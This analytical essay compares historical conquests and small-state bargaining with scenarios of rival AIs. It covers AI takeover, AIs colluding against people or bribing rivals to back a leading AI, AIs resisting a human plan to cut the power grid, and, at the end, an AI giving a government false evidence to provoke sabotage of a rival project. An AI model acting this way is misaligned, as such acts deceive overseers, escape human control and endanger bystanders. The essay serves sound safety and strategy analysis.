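Cortés came back in 1521 and captured Tenochtitlan with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of local warriors. Writers on AI risk often cite this conquest, and the British one in India, to show how a small but capable group can take over a larger population by exploiting its divisions. In both cases the invaders also had European rivals, but the Aztecs and the rulers of Bengal were still defeated. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited its survivors. The British East India Company spent decades fighting the French.

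Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a small state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then joined them. When the Spaniards fled from Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs offered Tlaxcala an alliance against them. A Tlaxcalan general, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the other leaders overruled him, and Cortés hanged him the next year.

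In Bengal, the East India Company plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, the Company had about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, against an army many times larger. Mir Jafar kept his part of that army out of the fighting, and the Company made him ruler.

| Local ally | What it gained | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Victory over the Aztecs, its own council, much of its land and some lasting privileges | Independence, tribute and labour, and most of its people to epidemics |
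| Mir Jafar | The throne of Bengal | Enormous payments to the Company, which replaced him in 1760 and restored him in 1763 |
| The rulers of Hyderabad, allied with the Company from 1798 | Protection, and a throne that their family kept until 1948 | Control of foreign policy, and the money to pay for the Company's troops |
| Indian soldiers in the Company's army | Regular pay | Any real chance of senior command |

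Tlaxcala's choice was not obviously foolish, since it had a dangerous enemy next door and the epidemics would probably have reached it whatever it did. But many local states made similar choices, which together helped Spain conquer the whole region. Mir Jafar did worse. He owed his throne to the Company, so he had nobody to turn to when it asked for more. In 1765, soon after his death, the Company took over collecting Bengal's taxes.

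People also disagree about how much it mattered which invader a local population sided with. Ruthenis illustrated his case for an alliance of AIs with two industrial nations that agree to cheat a tribe. A commenter on his essay objects that outcomes for local peoples varied a lot, and thinks the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock partly because of which colonisers they allied with. Ruthenis asks in reply how often the colonised ended up better off by playing both sides. The Cherokee example supports both views, since they survived as a nation, but the United States forced most of them off their land in the 1830s and thousands died.

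The comparison with AI is flawed in several ways, some of which make people's position look better. People build AIs, own the computers they run on and can test them first, whereas the Aztecs had no part in making the Spaniards. People also know about the danger in advance, though they may not believe the warnings. The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because people looking for examples of takeovers tend to choose successful ones. The French, for instance, failed in India despite having local allies.

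Other differences make people's position look worse. Spain and the Company wanted taxpayers and labourers, so they had reason to keep most of the population alive and leave some local rulers in place. An AI with enough robots would need neither taxpayers nor labourers. The Company took about a century after Plassey to gain control of most of India, during which Indian rulers bought European guns and hired European officers. People might have far less time to learn from a rival AI's methods. Tlaxcala could defend its privileges in Spanish courts and send embassies to the king because the Spaniards had laws and a religion that gave its appeals some weight. People could do something similar only if the victorious AI accepted rules that protected them.

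### When large rivals bid for a small one's help

Small states sometimes gain from a contest between large ones. In 1975 Iceland, which had about 220,000 people and no army, claimed the right to control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. But Iceland was a member of NATO, and the base at Keflavík helped NATO track Soviet submarines. When Iceland threatened to close the base, Britain's allies pressed for a settlement. In June 1976 Britain accepted the 200-mile limit, and in return Iceland let a small number of British trawlers fish there for a few months.

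Iceland had something that the United States badly wanted and the Soviet Union would have liked it to lose, and Iceland could take it away without much help. Poland was less fortunate in the eighteenth century. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but each could gain more by taking part of Poland than by protecting it from the others. They divided it in three stages, and by 1795 no Polish state was left.

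Suppose a power station's owner would sell its output for as little as 10, and the electricity is worth 100 to one AI and 80 to another. If the AIs bid against each other, the price should rise to about 80. If they agree on a price first, as Anthropic's agents did in their simulated market, the owner might get little more than 10.

The owner also has to worry about theft. If either AI could seize the station at a cost of 30, neither would pay more than 30 for the electricity, however much they disliked each other. Britain could have sunk Iceland's patrol boats quite easily, but doing so would have badly damaged it politically. People would gain most from rivalry between AIs while people controlled something that the AIs couldn't take by force without similarly serious losses.

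## Can people protect themselves by keeping AIs in competition?

Iceland gained from a rivalry it did not create. AI developers could create one deliberately by making sure that there are several powerful AIs and that none gets far ahead. How well this protected them would depend on how many of the AIs sided with them, how strong those AIs were, and whether the others kept opposing each other.

### One gamble or many

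Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to explain why they prefer several superintelligences to one. In it, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will share human values, which might be enough to protect people even though most AIs are misaligned.

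Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, but don't specify its size. The table shows why the size matters, assuming that whether one AI is aligned doesn't depend on whether another is.

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least 5% are aligned | Chance that at least 30% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | Less than 0.0001% |

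As the number of AIs grows, the aligned share gets closer to a tenth. This helps people if they need only one AI in 20 to be aligned. If they need three in ten, they are more likely to have enough with a single AI than with ten, and with 100 they will almost certainly have too few.

The AIs' chances of being aligned may also be correlated, because developers use similar training methods. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes every AI misaligned, and that otherwise each has a 20 per cent chance of being aligned. Each AI's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one ally among ten is 45 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if their chances were independent. Adding more AIs could not raise it above 50 per cent. More varied designs would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it might then be harder to align all the AIs with one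 strategy.

If aligned AIs made up a tenth of all AIs, they might have much less than a tenth of the power. They would have only about 5 per cent if they were half as effective as the others because they refused to steal, blackmail or cut corners. They could still decide the outcome if the other AIs were evenly split between two rival sides.

The thought experiment leaves out one advantage of having several AIs. If the first AI can't lock in its lead, developers can study what went wrong with it and do better with the next, so the 10 per cent might rise over time.

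Lasting war could cancel these gains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if persistent conflict is likely enough, people might be safer risking extinction once, with a single AI. If one ally among ten AIs is enough to protect people, the 65 per cent chance of having at least one is also their chance of surviving without war. If there were also a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that destroyed humanity, they would have about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century. Their overall chance of surviving the century would then be about 9 per cent, slightly worse than with the single AI.

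Alignment would not rule out such a war either, since well-behaved AIs can also be rivals. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that when people compete for control of an AI, their conflicting instructions and offers of side deals could lead even a well-meaning AI to act against some of them.

The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues, however, that people could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, controlled by a few governments. If each owner had a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 4 per cent with four owners and about 39 per cent with 50. Extra AIs are therefore useful when people need allies, but dangerous when any one AI, or its owner, can do irreparable harm.

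### Pulling down the leader

People might not need any aligned AIs if the misaligned ones kept each other in check. The online essay on conflict between hostile AIs calls this the "crabs in a bucket" scenario, after the idea that crabs pull back any crab that tries to climb out. The scenario supposes that whichever AI defeats humanity will also gain the means to destroy the other AIs, perhaps with a single weapon. When one AI gets close to winning, the others therefore have an urgent reason to stop it, so they help people bring it down. They then do the same to each new leader.

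This scenario doesn't require any AI to care about people, but the other AIs must notice the leader's plan in time. An AI preparing a cyberattack may give much less warning than an army massing at a border. The others must also be strong enough together to win, and they must all refuse any better offer from the leader.

If the leader has 40 per cent of all power and four other AIs have 15 per cent each, the four together outweigh it by 60 to 40. But if one of them joins the leader, those two are ahead by 55 to 45. The leader could offer that AI 20 per cent of the future, more than the 15 per cent it might expect if the balance held, and still keep 80 per cent.

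The commitment problem helps protect people. Once the leading AI had won, nobody could make it keep its promises, so the other AI might prefer to keep the leader weak. If AIs ever learned to make promises they couldn't break, this protection would disappear.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studied language-model agents playing strategic games. In the basic version, with two agents, both attacked at once in 27 of the 52 games that ended in war. In the multipolar version, with more than two agents, 51 of 65 wars had more than one attacker. Larger groups have more possible attackers, which could explain the increase even if agents weren't joining forces. If the two agents in the basic version had attacked independently, three agents attacking independently at the same rate would produce joint attacks in about 79 per cent of wars, almost exactly the 78 per cent found in the multipolar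 version. The count of attackers also doesn't show whether they were attacking the leader or each other.

Even a reliable alliance against the leader would have to keep stopping attempts to take power. If it stopped 95 per cent of them, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten succeeded.

Stopping every AI that pulls ahead wouldn't necessarily leave people with any power either, as the comparison with chimpanzees in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests. People's strongest weapon is shutting down the power grid, since all the AIs depend on electricity and people survived without it for thousands of years. But they would have to be careful with this weapon, because planning to use it would threaten every AI at once. According to the essay, the AIs would all resist such a plan, though most would be glad to see people attack just one of them.

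### AIs that hold each other to account

The science-fiction writer David Brin has proposed a less violent version of this rivalry. He observes that people already control powerful institutions partly by setting them against each other. Lawyers challenge opposing lawyers, companies expose competitors' false claims, and journalists look for scandals that politicians want to hide. People rarely understand every detail of these contests, but they can often judge the result. Brin suggests giving AIs separate, lasting identities and rewarding those that expose wrongdoing by others. Each AI would then have a reputation to protect, and its rivals would have a reason to watch it.

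The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could make it hard for AIs to collude by using systems with different training and knowledge, giving each a narrow task, and keeping it from remembering past exchanges. A system that forgets each problem after working on it has little chance to build trust or repay a favour. It also can't be sure that the next system will accept an offer to collude instead of reporting it.

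Suppose a plot needs ten AIs to keep quiet, and each has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot has about an 11 per cent chance of staying secret if the AIs choose independently, but an 80 per cent chance if they are copies that all make the same choice. Drexler's case for diversity is therefore strong, but AIs sold under different names might have learned from much the same data, which would make their choices less independent.

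If Ruthenis is right that very capable AIs would ally against people, both proposals could fail. Differences in early training might not stop superintelligent AIs from cooperating if they came to reason alike. In Anthropic's simulated market, agents settled on identical prices without talking to each other, so separating AIs may not be enough even now. But those agents could all see the prices and set new ones in every round. Drexler's narrow, forgetful systems would have neither advantage, so the experiment is more a warning about how companies deploy agents than a refutation of his idea.

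Companies may not want such limited systems, however, because customers will pay for an assistant that remembers last month's work and can manage a project from start to finish. The more profitable systems would therefore also find it easier to form alliances.

Brin's proposal works less well against fast attacks. An AI might report a rival within a minute, but if the attack takes an hour and people need two days to check the report, they will respond too late. People could let other AIs act on reports immediately, but those AIs could then disable any AI they accused, including a rival they had accused falsely. Accountability between AIs seems most useful for slower wrongdoing, such as fraud or hidden faults in software, where people have time to compare competing accounts.

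### Making an attack less attractive

People could also try to make an AI less likely to attack its rivals. In the lag, attack and defence model, the leader wins if it can attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this model to look for ways to keep several AIs in existence.

People could keep AIs in competition by adding more AI projects, which would narrow the gaps between developers. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that more projects would make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable dangerous ones. They aren't sure that adding projects would make people safer overall.

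Stronger defences have fewer drawbacks. In the earlier example of an attack that takes ten days, a rival that lags by four days and needs seven to defend itself finishes its defence a day too late. If its developers had already found and fixed enough security flaws to save two of those seven days, it would finish on day nine and survive. The same work would make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into systems that people rely on.

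Limiting the AIs' resources could help too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The rival would be ready after 101 units, so the attacker wins by one unit. If scarce resources make both the attack and the defence take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 units and the rival is ready after 126, so it survives.

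Making peace more rewarding could deter the AI from attacking, even if it could still win. If trade with its rival raised the value of peace from 60 to 80 in the earlier starting case, the AI would attack only if its chance of success was above 75 per cent, instead of 50.

People could also try to make victory worth less to the AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest designing AIs that care much less about the distant future. Such an AI would gain little from having the universe to itself, because most of the benefits would come too late for it to care about. But it would also care less about losing future trade or facing retaliation, which are among the main reasons to keep the peace. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, every game ended in war when the agents knew it would last exactly ten periods. An AI with little interest in the future might behave similarly.

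Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest keeping AIs uncertain about each other's abilities, to encourage defence over attack. But they assume that the AIs don't bargain. If the AIs do bargain, secrecy could instead lead to the kind of war that Goldstein traces to private information. People would therefore need some idea of whether the AIs were likely to bargain to judge whether secrecy was safer.

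### When governments do it to each other

Governments could also sabotage the leading AI project before any AI became strong enough to take over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is named after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They have reason to do so whether the state looks likely to succeed or to lose control of its AI.

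The sabotage could begin with spying, followed by secret attacks that corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If these didn't work, a rival could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, or even bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that such attacks would be hard to prevent. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise someone had interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have agreed to it.

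Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several superintelligences to coexist, whereas MAIM would mainly delay the arrival of any superintelligence. MAIM is safer in one respect, because people would be dealing with other people instead of several AIs they might not control. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want states to use the time to develop inspections, perhaps with AIs that check a rival's project and report only whether it is keeping to agreed limits.

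The main difficulty is deciding when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments could therefore look at the same project and disagree about whether it threatened them. Under MAIM, one alarmed government is enough to trigger an attack. If each of four rivals independently had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one would attack it would be about 19 per cent.

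In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a related conclusion by examining the case for racing. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, a state that fell behind would have good reason to attack the leader's project before it was complete. If it could steal the leader's research instead, it might not need to attack, but the leader would then lose much of its advantage.

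A state that avoided war would still have to control an AI more powerful than any army. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the state failed, the AI could end up dominating the world instead. And if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it against their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore see war, loss of control and concentrated power as three barriers in a row. Even with an 80 per cent chance of getting past each one, a state would have only about a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three.

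They argue that states would do better to hold back together. This table gives the values from their example for one of two states:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by holding back if the other holds back, but does slightly better by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each allied AI gained by betraying a partner that held back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. That threshold is low, and inspections could help both states reach it.

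The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set here at 2. A government confident of controlling its AI might set it at 12, and would then race even if it were sure that the other state would hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), racing stops serving a state's own interests once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. The paper puts the actual risk at 15 per cent, based on surveys in which roughly 40 to 50 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Those answers show widespread concern, but they are not a measurement that would persuade a government that thought it could win.

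States might also race because they don't trust each other. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will build superintelligence because losing control is the smaller risk.

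Most people would probably rather live under a foreign government than die. Suppose a Chinese AI would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. Holding back then carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese domination. The United States should hold back if it considers domination less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which makes the same simplification in its model, notes that correcting it can also make racing more tempting, because a state that can survive defeat has less to fear from entering a race and losing, especially when the risk of an AI catastrophe is low.

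### Who pays if deterrence fails

Sabotaging an AI project would usually hurt other people more than those who decided to do it. Corrupted training data would mainly hurt the developer. An attack on a power station could cut off power to everyone it supplies, and an attack on a data centre could kill its staff and interrupt services for customers in other countries. If the conflict spread to targets unrelated to AI, almost anyone could be harmed.

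Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would protect many people from a direct attack on the data centres. It would do less for people who live near chip factories, many of which are in Taiwan, or who share a power grid with the data centres. Those people may have had no say in the race or in the decision to attack.

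An AI might lose less than people would in an attack on a data centre, because a copy of it in another country could survive when the workers inside could not. It might welcome an attack on another developer's project, and could encourage one by giving a nervous government false evidence that the project was a bid for dominance. The AI would then be using that government to attack a rival, endangering people who live near the target and have no part in the conflict.
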